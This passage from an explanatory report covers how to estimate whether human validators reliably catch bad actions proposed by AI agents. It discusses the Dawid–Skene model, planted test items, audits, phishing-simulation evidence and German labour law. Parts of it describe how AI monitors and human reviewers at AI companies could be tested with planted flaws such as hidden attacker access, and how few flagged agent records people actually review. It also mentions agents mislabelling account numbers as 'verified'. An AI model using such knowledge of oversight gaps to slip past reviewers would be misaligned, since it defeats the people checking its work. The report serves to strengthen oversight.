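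Giving the assistant to only one of two validators may also help. Suppose the assistant flags 90% of bad payments, and validators who use it refuse everything it flags but catch only 10% of the rest. One such validator catches 91% of bad payments, and adding a second raises the total to 91.9%. If the second validator instead works without the assistant and catches 60% of bad payments, whether or not the assistant would flag them, the total is 96.4%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since people tend to miss the same things as the AI.

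The firm can measure this overlap by sending the same planted item separately to two employees and counting how often both miss it. If each employee misses 40% of planted items, about 80 shared items would usually be enough to tell whether both miss 16% of them, as expected if their errors are independent, or 28%, as in the example with the hidden account numbers. If each of the five employees sees eight planted bad requests a month and every item goes to two people, the firm gets 20 shared items a month and needs about four months.

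## Can a validator's accuracy be estimated when nobody knows the right answers?

Planted items work only if the firm knows the right answers and keeps writing new items. Crowdsourcing clients can avoid both requirements by having several people judge the same items, then estimating the right answers and each person's error rates together.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), who wanted to measure errors in patients' records when nobody knew the true answer. In their paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, the example is a group of anaesthetists who read forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) reanalyze this example in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*.

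Applied to sign-off, the **Dawid–Skene model** assumes the following:

- Each request is really either bad or acceptable, though nobody observes which. The share of bad requests is the prevalence, *p*.
- Each reviewer has a fixed table of error rates, which gives the chance of each answer for each kind of request. With only two possible answers, the table comes down to reviewer *i*'s catch rate, *c*ᵢ, and false refusal rate, *f*ᵢ.
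- Among bad requests, one reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to another's, and the same is true among acceptable requests.

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this independence the key assumption and says the model simplifies reality but has proved very useful.

The next step is to write down how probable the observed answers are. For request *j*, let *a*ⱼ be the probability of the answers it received if it is bad. To get *a*ⱼ, multiply together *c*ᵢ for every reviewer who refused and 1 − *c*ᵢ for every reviewer who approved. Let *b*ⱼ be the probability of the same answers if the request is acceptable, which uses *f*ᵢ instead of *c*ᵢ. The probability of all the answers together, called the likelihood, is:

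*L* = ∏ⱼ [ *p* *a*ⱼ + (1 − *p*) *b*ⱼ ]

The best estimates are the values of *p*, *c*ᵢ and *f*ᵢ that maximize *L*. Dawid and Skene searched for them with the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps.

The **expectation step** takes the current error rates as correct and calculates the probability *q*ⱼ that each request is bad:

*q*ⱼ = *p* *a*ⱼ / [ *p* *a*ⱼ + (1 − *p*) *b*ⱼ ]

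The **maximization step** takes these probabilities as correct and recalculates the prevalence and error rates. A request with *q*ⱼ = 0.67 counts as 0.67 of a bad request and 0.33 of an acceptable one:

*p* = sum of all *q*ⱼ / number of requests

*c*ᵢ = sum of *q*ⱼ over the requests that *i* refused / sum of *q*ⱼ over the requests that *i* judged

*f*ᵢ = sum of (1 − *q*ⱼ) over the requests that *i* refused / sum of (1 − *q*ⱼ) over the requests that *i* judged

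The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

### One round with three reviewers

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each judge the same ten requests. The algorithm needs a first guess at each *q*ⱼ. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) uses the share of reviewers who gave the answer, so if two of the three refused a request, its *q*ⱼ starts at 67%.

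| Requests | Ana | Ben | Cara | Chance of being bad, first guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuses | refuses | refuses | 100% | 99% |
| 2 and 3 | refuses | refuses | approves | 67% | 94% |
| 4 and 5 | approves | approves | refuses | 33% | 7% |
| 6 to 10 | approves | approves | approves | 0% | 1% |

The first guesses add up to three bad requests out of ten, so the estimated prevalence is 30%. Ana refused requests 1, 2 and 3, which count as 1 + 0.67 + 0.67 = 2.33 bad requests. Her catch rate is therefore 2.33/3, or 78%. The remaining 0.67 counts as acceptable, so her false refusal rate is 0.67 out of seven acceptable requests, or 9.5%. Ben gave the same answers, so his rates are the same. Cara's catch rate is 56% and her false refusal rate is 19%.

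These rates then give new probabilities. For request 2, which Ana and Ben refused and Cara approved, the two possibilities are:

bad: 0.30 × 0.778 × 0.778 × 0.444 = 0.081

acceptable: 0.70 × 0.095 × 0.095 × 0.810 = 0.005

The chance that request 2 is bad is therefore 0.081/0.086, or 94%. Cara's approval now counts for less because she disagrees with her colleagues more often than they disagree with each other.

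With more rounds, the estimates settle at a perfect record for Ana and Ben. Cara's catch rate settles at 33% and her false refusal rate at 29%. Ten requests are too few to show that anyone is perfect. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are usually implausible. Their software avoids this by adding a weak initial assumption about each reviewer, equivalent to about eight earlier ratings with 60% of them right. Jin and colleagues describe the shortage of answers per worker as the model's main weakness.

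In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) compared the method with majority voting on five sets of real answers from large crowdsourcing jobs. The method was more accurate on all five. The share of wrong final answers fell from 24% to 11% for identifying bird species and from 27% to 16% for judging web search results. On the other three sets, it fell by three to five percentage points.

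### What the method needs

The model needs enough overlap between reviewers. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, show why by counting the unknowns and the data available to estimate them. Each reviewer has two unknown error rates, and the prevalence is also unknown, so *R* reviewers give 2*R* + 1 unknowns. If they all judge the same requests, there are 2ᴿ possible patterns of answers, which give 2ᴿ − 1 independent frequencies.

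| Reviewers | Unknowns | Independent facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Three reviewers are therefore the minimum, unless the firm already knows some of the error rates. Three provide just enough facts for the estimates. With four, the firm has six more facts than it needs and can use them to test whether the assumption of independent errors fits the data.

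Reviewers must also be better than chance. The likelihood stays the same if "bad" and "acceptable" are swapped throughout, so it can't show which group is the bad one. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to AI systems that grade other systems' work, chooses the version that agrees better with the majority. This is sensible only if reviewers, on the whole, refuse bad requests more often than acceptable ones.

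Zhang and colleagues' proof that their version of the method works requires more than that. They divide the reviewers into three groups, and within each group the right answer must be more likely than the wrong one for both kinds of request. Each group must therefore catch more than 50% of bad requests on average, whereas the people who tested Claude Code caught 13.6%.

Finally, the reviewers' errors must be independent. The model treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so Walter and Irwig warn that it will underestimate error rates if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. It can also make a good reviewer look bad. In the example, Ana and Ben may agree because neither checks account numbers. Requests 4 and 5 would then be frauds that only Cara noticed, yet the model rates her the worst of the three.

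### Two people who approve everything

Reviewers who don't read the requests are the more serious problem for sign-off. Suppose Ana and Ben now approve all ten requests without looking, while Cara reads them carefully and correctly refuses three bad ones.

If the algorithm starts from a majority vote, it counts every request as acceptable, because at least two of the three reviewers approved each one. The estimated prevalence of bad requests is therefore zero, and all three of Cara's refusals count as mistakes. This gives her a false refusal rate of 30%, while Ana and Ben have a rate of zero. The next expectation step multiplies by the prevalence of zero, so every request stays acceptable and the algorithm stops. The firm would conclude that it has no bad requests and that Cara needs retraining.

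EM can stop at different answers depending on where it starts, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so analysts often try several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. That doesn't help here. Suppose the algorithm starts by giving each of Cara's three refusals a probability *s* of being right, and treats the other seven requests as acceptable. The maximization step gives *p* = 0.3*s*, a catch rate of 100% for Cara, and a false refusal rate of 0.3(1 − *s*)/(1 − 0.3*s*). Putting these into the expectation step gives:

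*q* = 0.3*s* / [ 0.3*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*) ] = *s*

The algorithm returns exactly the number it started with.

| First guess that a request Cara refused is bad | Prevalence | Cara's catch rate | Cara's false refusal rate | Ana's and Ben's catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | unknown | 30% | unknown |
| 33% | 10% | 100% | 22% | 0% |
| 100% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

All three results have the same likelihood. Ana's and Ben's answers never vary, so the data show only that Cara refused 30% of the requests. The firm is again judging a validator by the approval rate alone.

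Raykar and Yu explain why constant answers give the model no information. An answer changes the odds that an item is bad only if the reviewer gives it at different rates for bad and acceptable items. Someone who approves everything refuses 0% of bad requests and 0% of acceptable ones, so their approval doesn't change the odds. The same would be true if Ana refused one request in thirty at random.

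Crowdsourcing clients can tolerate many such workers because they hire so many people. One of Zhang and colleagues' data sets had 762 workers, and a few experts can be enough to make the method accurate. A firm with five validators may not have three who read the requests. It could add planted items to the data, and Jin and colleagues cite earlier work that improved the model's estimates this way. But if two of the three reviewers approve everything, nearly all the useful information will come from the planted items.

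### The cost when bad requests are rare

Even if everyone reads carefully, the firm needs a lot of repeated work to learn anything. If it sends 200 of its monthly payment requests to three employees each instead of one, it adds 400 judgements. At a prevalence of 1%, those 200 requests will include about two bad ones, with a 13% chance of none. Two bad requests are too few to estimate anyone's catch rate with any precision, even if the firm later finds out which ones they were. Planting eight bad requests a month for each of the five employees adds only 40 judgements, and all 40 have known answers.

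Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any method of estimation. The expected squared error in the estimate of a reviewer's error rates for one kind of item shrinks no faster than 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of items of that kind the reviewer has judged. Thousands of acceptable payments therefore give a precise estimate of the false refusal rate but leave the catch rate uncertain.

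Walter and Irwig give a real example with more bad items than the firm would have. Three radiologists each looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs in chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. All three found nothing in 1,513 of the men. The model estimated that 5.4% had the condition, or about 91 men, and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of these cases. The standard errors were 11, 17 and 12 percentage points. The second radiologist's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 69%.

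If somebody had known which 91 men were ill, the standard errors would have been four or five points. Not knowing the right answers made the estimates two or three times less precise. If 1% of payments are bad, the firm would have to send every request to three people for about four and a half months to collect 91 bad payments, which would add about 18,000 judgements.

### Signs of weak review in the logs

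The firm could also look for signs that its validators have stopped paying attention. This takes little effort because the approval software can record how long a request was open and what the validator clicked on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists several patterns that may indicate weak review, though each could also have a harmless cause.

| Pattern | Possible harmless cause |
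|---|---|
| Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same | The validator has learned where to look |
| Review time doesn't grow with the complexity of the request | The screen now gathers the relevant facts in one place |
| The validator refuses fewer requests | The agent makes fewer mistakes, or the validator makes fewer false refusals |
| The validator asks for less evidence | The agent now attaches the order and invoice from the start |

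A falling refusal rate is particularly hard to interpret because an improvement in accuracy can lower it more than a complete failure to catch bad requests. Suppose 1% of requests are bad, and a validator catches 75% of them but wrongly refuses 2% of acceptable requests. The validator will refuse about 2.7% of all requests. If they halve their false refusals, the rate falls to 1.7%. If they instead stop catching any bad requests, it falls only to 2.0%.

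*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found mixed evidence on whether people who review code written by AI agents become less careful with experience. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, which is consistent with less careful review. But they also took longer to respond after an agent submitted code. The paper suggests that reviewers may have built up a backlog or put off routine submissions, so the longer delay doesn't mean they spent longer reading.

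The study also calculated how much each reviewer's approval rate changed for each agent. This is a useful check for a firm with several agents. If a validator's refusals fall for only one agent, that agent may have improved. If they fall for all agents at once, including one that the firm hasn't updated, the cause is more likely a change in the validator.

Logs are better evidence that a check didn't happen than that it did. If the supplier's usual account number appears only in the order record, a validator who approved the payment without opening that record can't have compared the numbers, unless they already knew the usual one. But a validator who opened the record may have looked only at the amount, like the people in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study who ran the wrong checks.

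The signs also become less useful once validators know about them. A validator who knows that the firm times each review can leave a request open while doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people have a reason to aim for it, and point out that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance. It seems more sensible to use the signs to choose which approvals to recheck than to measure accuracy.

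### Checking a random sample later

Having an expert recheck a random sample of real decisions is a compromise between planting items and having several people judge every request. The requests are real, so the validator can't recognize them as tests, and the expert needs to check only a small share of all decisions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists the quality of sampled reviews as evidence that approval works, along with the time validators take and how often they edit or reject proposals.

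A simple random sample finds few missed payments. The firm can improve on it by sampling some approvals more heavily, as long as it chooses at random within each group and records each approval's probability of selection. Each missed payment the expert finds then counts as 1 divided by that probability.

Suppose the five employees refuse 12 of the month's 20 bad payments and approve the other eight. The expert checks all the refusals and confirms that those 12 payments were bad. Of the approvals, 200 involve a recently changed account number or took only a few seconds, and these include six of the eight bad payments the employees approved. The expert checks half of these 200 and 5% of the remaining 1,750 or so, about 190 approvals in total. On average, this would find 3.1 of the eight bad payments, while a simple random sample of the same size would find 0.8.

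If the expert finds three missed payments in the heavily sampled group and none in the other, the estimated number missed is 3/0.5 = 6. The team's estimated catch rate is then 12/(12 + 6), or 67%, which is close to the true 60%. But if the expert also finds one in the other group, that payment counts as 20, so the estimated number missed rises to 26 and the catch rate falls to 32%. One month's audit is therefore too noisy to rely on. The firm would need to combine several months of audits to judge the team, and far more to judge individual employees.

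*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends the same kind of audit, with known selection probabilities, for judges that assess the work of AI agents. It shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the records they read, so rates measured with one agent may not apply to another. A firm that replaces its invoice agent should therefore not assume that its validators' old catch rates still hold, because the new agent may make different mistakes or describe its requests more persuasively. The paper also proposes tracking results with a confidence sequence, a type of interval that remains valid however often it is checked. This would suit a firm that reviews its figures every month, since repeatedly checking an ordinary interval makes a false alarm more likely. The paper does not test the full procedure on live AI judges.

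The expert's own mistakes can distort an audit's estimate of validator accuracy. Walter and Irwig warn that if analysts treat a fallible check as perfect, they will overestimate the errors of the people they compare with it. But if the expert misses the same swapped account numbers as the validators, the validators will look better than they are. The expert should therefore not see the original decision, and should have more information than the validator had. Doing the audit a few weeks later helps, because the expert can then phone the supplier and ask whether the money arrived.

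## What changes when the validator is an employee?

A crowdsourcing client can block a worker who gets a few test items wrong and have no further dealings with that person. The invoice firm has five validators and will still be working with them next month, so before it copies crowdsourcing methods, it needs to check whether their assumptions hold for employees.

There is little direct evidence about employees who validate AI actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on overseeing AI is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. But employers have long tested their staff with simulated phishing, which imitates the emails criminals use to steal passwords or spread harmful software. Those tests cover tens of thousands of employees and show what a score can reveal about an individual and how people feel about being tested.

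### When only two people can do the job

A large crowdsourcing job can have hundreds of workers, so losing one hardly matters. A firm may have only two people who know its suppliers well enough to judge an unusual payment. Suppose one of them catches 75% of bad payments, the other catches 50%, and they split the requests equally. Together they catch 62.5%. If the firm removes the weaker validator, the stronger one has to handle twice as many requests. The firm will then catch fewer bad payments than before if the extra load pushes that person's catch rate below 62.5%.

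It may be better to keep both validators and have them separately check the largest payments. If either can block a payment and their errors are independent, they will catch 87.5% of bad payments, compared with 75% for the stronger validator alone. Even if their errors overlap somewhat, the weaker validator can be a useful second reviewer.

Qualified people may also become harder to find. The industry analyst Fern Halper gives the example of call centres in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. AI agents there now do much of the work that junior staff used to do, so the people who step in for difficult cases have had less chance to learn the process. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee agents should regularly do the underlying task without AI. At the invoice firm, each validator could match a few invoices to orders by hand every month.

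### A low score is weak grounds for discipline

If the firm issued a warning whenever a validator caught fewer than six of the month's eight planted bad requests, even someone who catches 80% of them in the long run would have a 93% chance of at least one warning in a year. A crowdsourcing client can tolerate such mistakes because it has other workers. An employee dismissed over such warnings may be able to challenge the dismissal in court, where the firm would have to defend a decision that depended largely on luck.

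Mitchell and colleagues propose a milder use of the results. They suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. If the person overseeing the agent misses one, the employer can respond with a break, a rotation to other work or retraining. One advantage is that people don't have to notice that their own attention has slipped. However, the proposal comes from a position paper, which did not try it out.

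They also don't specify how many misses should trigger each response. The table shows how often validators of different ability would reach each of three possible thresholds in a month with eight planted bad requests.

| Misses in a month | Possible response | Validator who catches 80% | Validator who catches 50% | Validator who catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | A short break and a look at the missed item | 83% | over 99% | almost 100% |
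| At least 3 | Retraining, and a recheck of recent approvals | 20% | 86% | almost 100% |
| At least 5 | Other work until the firm finds the cause | 1% | 36% | over 99% |

A good validator would miss at least one planted item in most months, so the response to a single miss has to be one that nobody minds. A rule that moves people to other work after five misses would rarely affect a good validator and would quickly catch someone who approves almost everything.

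Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could take data meant to support overseers and use it in their performance reviews. That would also make the data less accurate, because a validator whose pay depends on their results on planted items has a reason to learn to recognize those items, or to refuse anything slightly odd and leave colleagues to sort out the false refusals.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar tests for people who review the work of AI agents inside the companies that develop them. The companies would plant flaws, such as a code change that secretly gives an attacker access, and report what share got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. For major decisions reserved for people, they would plant flawed proposals from agents and count how many the decision-makers overruled. Pistillo and colleagues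 work at Apollo Research, which has tested AI monitors with planted failures. As of November 2026, they knew of no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

Anthropic would learn little about its reviewers from a single figure for the monitors and reviewers together. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. If the monitors flagged 1,000 planted flaws and reviewers picked flagged records at random, the reviewers would see fewer than one planted flaw on average. In practice, software filters the records first, so a serious flaw probably has a better chance of reaching a person. But the company would still have to give some of the flaws directly to its reviewers to find out what they catch.

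### Validators who have a stake in the answer

An employee often has reasons to prefer one answer, unlike a crowd worker labeling a photograph, who usually doesn't care which label is right. The most common reason is probably that it saves time.

Suppose a bad payment costs the firm $8,000 on average. If 1% of requests are bad, the expected loss is $80 per request, so a five-minute check that would reveal the problem is well worth paying for. But if the firm expects 30 decisions an hour, a validator who makes that check on every request will miss the target. If the validator skips the check, any loss falls on the firm, which may never trace it to a particular approval. *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Distler, 2023) found that people who felt under time pressure when answering emails were more likely to behave insecurely.

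A validator may also report to the manager who wants the payment made. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an agent's output not benefit from approving it, and that employers remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking. Approval and benefit are hard to separate when the validator is the agent's user, as with most coding agents. Users have a good reason to protect their own files, but each refusal delays their own work.

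Planted items are likely to miss much of the pressure that colleagues put on a validator to approve requests. Nobody is waiting for a planted payment, so a validator might refuse it and still approve a similar real one because the head of sales has phoned twice about it. The firm could ask managers to chase some planted payments, but those managers would then be deceiving their own staff. A simpler precaution is to have somebody else review requests from a validator's own manager.

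Validators also need the authority to say no. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, told TechTarget that a named person must be able to object "without penalty", because otherwise nobody will. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of a computational biology laboratory, concludes that for oversight to be effective, people must also know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and step in early enough to matter. It argues that the companies that build and deploy agents should share responsibility for these conditions. A firm that hides the account number therefore shouldn't blame the validator for missing a swap.

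*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of phishing training, found that rewards did not make employees behave more securely. Phishing is a different task from validating AI actions, but the result is a reason to remove the penalties for careful checking before offering bonuses for it.

### What simulated phishing reveals about individual scores

In a simulated phishing campaign, the employer sends employees a fake phishing email and records who clicks the link, which often leads to a page with training material. The email works much like a planted bad request, but these tests usually measure only one kind of mistake, so an employee who never opens any email will pass every time.

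*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments. UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months. It used ten emails and randomly divided the employees into groups that received different selections of them.

Click rates depended heavily on the email. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Only 7.6% clicked on an email about enrolling in benefits, although it and the vacation email both concerned staff benefits. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), which covers 36 organizations and more than 68,000 emails, also found large differences between types of email and between industries.

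A validator's score depends partly on which errors they see. Crowdsourcing clients can reduce this problem by giving everyone the same kind of task, but in a firm, one validator may handle routine reorders while another handles new foreign suppliers. Suppose both would catch 90% of duplicate invoices and 40% of swapped account numbers. If one sees six duplicates and two swaps, the expected score is 78%. If the other sees two duplicates and six swaps, it is 53%. Their expected scores differ by 25 points even though they are equally good at catching each type of error. Before comparing validators, the firm should give them the same mix of errors or adjust for the difference.

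The San Diego results also show that a clean record is weak evidence of reliability. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked on a test email. By the end, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails and fell for the eighth. Luck can explain much of this. If every employee had been equally likely to click on a given email, about 1% would have failed four or more tests. The actual figure was 3.5%, so employees do differ, but a list of repeat offenders would also include some who were just unlucky.

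*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined these differences over a longer period, using the records of 19,341 university employees who received up to 17 simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. Of the people who clicked on one email, 20% also clicked on the next one they received, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. At these rates, people who clicked on the last email would account for only about a quarter of the clicks on the next, so training only them would miss most of the people who click next.

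The gap between 20% and 9% could exist because some employees are always more likely to click, or because clicking and seeing the training page changes how people behave. Hydari and colleagues conclude that most repeat clicking reflects stable differences between employees. They estimate that the experience itself raises the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. At the top of that wide range, the experience would explain about two-thirds of the gap, which doesn't fit their conclusion very well.

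To explain why training could make people click more, Hydari and colleagues suggest that some employees may be emboldened when they click and nothing bad happens. The effect largely disappeared when the training page appealed to emotions, explained mental shortcuts or urged people to report suspicious emails. A validator who approves a planted payment also suffers no real loss, so the firm should show the validator what would have happened if the payment had been real.

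### What employees can do that strangers cannot

The main reason to use an employee as a validator is that employees know things no client could put into a task description. For example, a validator may remember that a supplier closed its overseas branch last year, and so find an invoice from that branch suspicious even though every field looks normal.

Training should also be more useful when the validator is an employee. An employee who learns in January to check account numbers can do it all year, whereas a crowdsourcing client may never see a trained worker again. But the evidence from phishing training is disappointing. At UC San Diego Health, employees who received training after a click had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower, on average, than a control group that received none. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only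 24% of sessions.

People who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later tests than people who received the same kind of training but did not finish it. This may be because more careful people are more likely to finish. But Ho and colleagues found no such benefit among people who finished reading a static page, which suggests that people learned something from the interactive exercise.

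Validators may respond better to training because reviewing requests is part of their job, whereas most employees see email security as a distraction from their work. The firm can also give validators paid time for training instead of a web page they can close. It should still expect limited results if validators miss errors mainly through inattention. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* concluded that even the most susceptible employees fell for phishing more through inattention than ignorance, and that forcing them to take training did not help. But in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study, skilled programmers fixed far more faults than beginners did, so knowledge probably matters more when the errors are technical.

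A crowd worker usually has to choose one of the answers on the screen, but an employee checking a payment can phone the supplier or ask a colleague why the amount has doubled. The approval screen should therefore let validators hold a payment while they find out more, as well as approve or reject it. If a validator holds a planted bad request, the firm should count that as a catch, since the payment would not have gone through. It should also count how often validators hold acceptable requests.

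An employee who finds a fraud can warn everyone else, which may be worth more than stopping one payment. Some people seem much more inclined to do this than others. In Hydari and colleagues' data, 43% of employees who reported one simulated phishing email also reported the next, compared with 4% of those who had not reported the first. Employees were far more consistent in whether they reported emails than in whether they clicked on them, so a firm might learn more about its validators from who reports problems than from who misses a particular item.

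Finally, the firm knows who approved each payment and can ask that person why. The validator can explain that the order record was missing or that the agent had labeled the new account number "verified" in its summary, whereas a client who gets a wrong answer from an anonymous worker usually learns only that it was wrong. But people will only be this frank if they don't expect to be punished. Distler found that other people helped participants recognize phishing, but the participants who fell for it told nobody.

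### What hidden tests can cost in trust

Employees may feel that their employer has tricked them by planting test items, whereas crowdworkers expect such items and have no long relationship with the client to damage.

*Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) measured these reactions at a large German university hospital, which sent simulated phishing emails to 7,044 employees. Of the people who tried to log in on the fake website, 530 answered a short survey. Sixty per cent said they were at least moderately scared, 41% felt ashamed, 36% felt guilty and 25% felt hostile. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond, and it did not ask about positive reactions. Still, this is a lot of distress, given that the hospital told people immediately after they fell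 for the exercise that it had no professional consequences.

The content of a test can make the reaction much worse. After years of layoffs and wage cuts, the American newspaper company Tribune Publishing caused public outrage by sending its staff fake emails that promised bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000 (Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2025, *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*). A planted payment is less personal, but a firm could make a similar mistake by planting a fake request about a colleague's redundancy pay.

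Schwab and colleagues also ran an experiment on what makes these tests acceptable. They asked 793 people in the UK to imagine a planned campaign at their company and rate it from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 10 (fully acceptable). The researchers varied whether employees had agreed to the campaign, whether the email promised more money, and what happened to people who clicked.

| Feature of the campaign | Change in acceptance |
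|---|---|
| Employees gave their consent beforehand | +0.9 |
| The email promised a pay rise | −0.5 |
| People who clicked had to take training | +0.3 (could be chance) |
| People who clicked had to attend an interview | −1.6 |
| People who clicked lost their jobs | −3.4 |

The consequences of failing a test affected acceptance more than consent did. Training did not detectably reduce acceptance, which supports Mitchell and colleagues' choice of breaks and retraining over punishment. But the participants judged an imaginary company, and people may feel differently about a test they have actually failed. Employees may also find it hard to refuse when their employer asks for consent, so a signed form doesn't prove they are happy with the arrangement.

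Validators who feel watched might also sabotage the tests, for example by deliberately approving items they recognize as planted. Schwab and colleagues found little sign of this. Most participants said they would be very unlikely to click on an email they knew was a test, whatever the consequences, and only 11 gave protest as a reason for clicking.

### What a German employer must do first

In the European Union, a record of how many planted payments a named employee missed is personal data. According to a summary by the software vendor Aivy, the General Data Protection Regulation requires the employer to have a legal basis for collecting the data (Article 6) and to tell employees what it collects, how much and why (Article 13). If the monitoring is extensive, the employer must also assess the risks and the protective measures in writing beforehand (Article 35). The employer can probably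 meet these duties without revealing which payments are planted, but it would struggle to justify keeping the whole programme secret.

Many German firms also have a works council, a body that employees elect to represent them. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) advises employers to consider two of the council's rights in every AI project. One is the general right to information under section 80 of the Works Constitution Act. The other is co-determination under section 87, which means the employer can't act alone on certain matters. If the employer and council can't agree on one of these, a conciliation board can decide.

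Those matters include "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", in the law firm Luther's translation. According to GÖRG's *IT co-determination updates*, the Federal Labour Court counts any system that can store performance data. On that reading, software that logs who approved which payment would qualify even without planted test items. For public employers, the Federal Administrative Court has required actual "monitoring pressure", which a programme of hidden tests would probably create.

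Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* describes a regional court ruling that employers need not negotiate the details of data protection with the works council, although they must still be able to show that their use of the data is lawful. Luther complains that some councils obstruct new software for the sake of it. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, argues that councils should rule out performance monitoring from the start, because it is what employees fear most about digital assistants.

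Following the right procedure doesn't guarantee that a scheme is lawful. *1 ABR 46/15* (2017), a decision of Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), concerned an insurance company that wanted software to produce weekly statistics on each claims handler's processed cases, answered calls, call lengths and backlog. When the company and the works council couldn't agree, a conciliation board imposed a version with safeguards. A group leader would see an individual's figures only if they differed from the group average by more than a set percentage. More senior managers would not see names, and access to the reports would expire after 12 or 26 weeks.

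The court struck the scheme down anyway. It held that permanently recording and evaluating individual steps of people's work throughout their working hours seriously intruded on their personal rights, and that the employer's interests did not justify this. A firm that logs how long every request stays open and what the validator clicks on risks a similar ruling. Planted items should be easier to defend, because they cover perhaps 16 of an employee's 400 monthly requests rather than the whole working day. But the decision did not concern planted tests, so a firm can't be sure how a court would treat them.

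An employer can't justify routine tests of every validator as a search for fraud. The Bundesarbeitsgericht held in *2 AZR 395/15* (2016), a case about covert monitoring, that collecting employees' data to uncover crimes requires an initial suspicion that goes beyond vague hints. Routine tests begin without such suspicion, so the employer needs a different justification, such as protecting its payments from errors.

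The German hospital is a good example of how to get approval. Its security team and the researchers took the plan to management, the data protection officer and two works councils. They held a workshop with the councils and changed the design in response to their concerns. The councils then approved the tests on behalf of the staff, who did not know about them beforehand. Nobody stored the passwords people typed in, and the hospital analyzed results only for groups, with a target of at least 100 people in each.

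### Should employees know about the tests, and who should see the scores?

An employer can announce a testing programme without announcing each test item. Employees at UC San Diego Health knew that their employer sent simulated phishing emails but not when, and it assured them that the results would not affect their employment. Airport screeners likewise know that their software inserts fictional threats.

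Pistillo and colleagues warn that planted tests probably overstate what reviewers catch in real work, because people who know about a programme are more careful. That would be a serious problem for a one-off test. But if the firm plants items all year and validators can't tell which ones are planted, the extra care becomes part of normal work, and the score describes how validators perform under the conditions in which they actually review payments.

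A testing programme is also hard to keep secret. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long phishing study, divided employees into 30 groups to make them less likely to warn each other. If five validators share an office, the first to learn that a refused payment was a test will probably tell the others. The firm would lose the secrecy within weeks and might also lose the validators' trust, so it is better to explain the programme at the start.

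The firm must also decide whether to keep individual scores. A team score shows much sooner whether the approval step works, and it gives the firm less reason to blame individuals for a badly designed screen or an impossible workload. But a team score can hide one person who approves everything. If four validators each catch 80% of bad payments and the fifth catches none, the team still catches 64%.

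Small teams also make anonymity difficult. A group of five cannot meet the hospital's minimum of 100. In a team of two, a validator who knows the team's result and their own can work out the other validator's by subtraction.

A reasonable compromise would be to show each validator their own results and give managers only the team's. Someone outside the management line could see individual results and step in when a validator misses at least five of eight items. A validator who catches 80% of items would miss that many only about once in eight years. That person would first check whether the items were fair and the screen showed the necessary facts, then offer the validator help. The firm would have to agree these rules with the works council in advance, including a ban on using the scores for pay or dismissal.

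## How good must human sign-off be to count as oversight?

Suppose the invoice firm has tested its validators fairly and found that they catch 60% of bad payments. Whether that is good enough depends on what the firm wants sign-off to achieve.

### What sign-off is for

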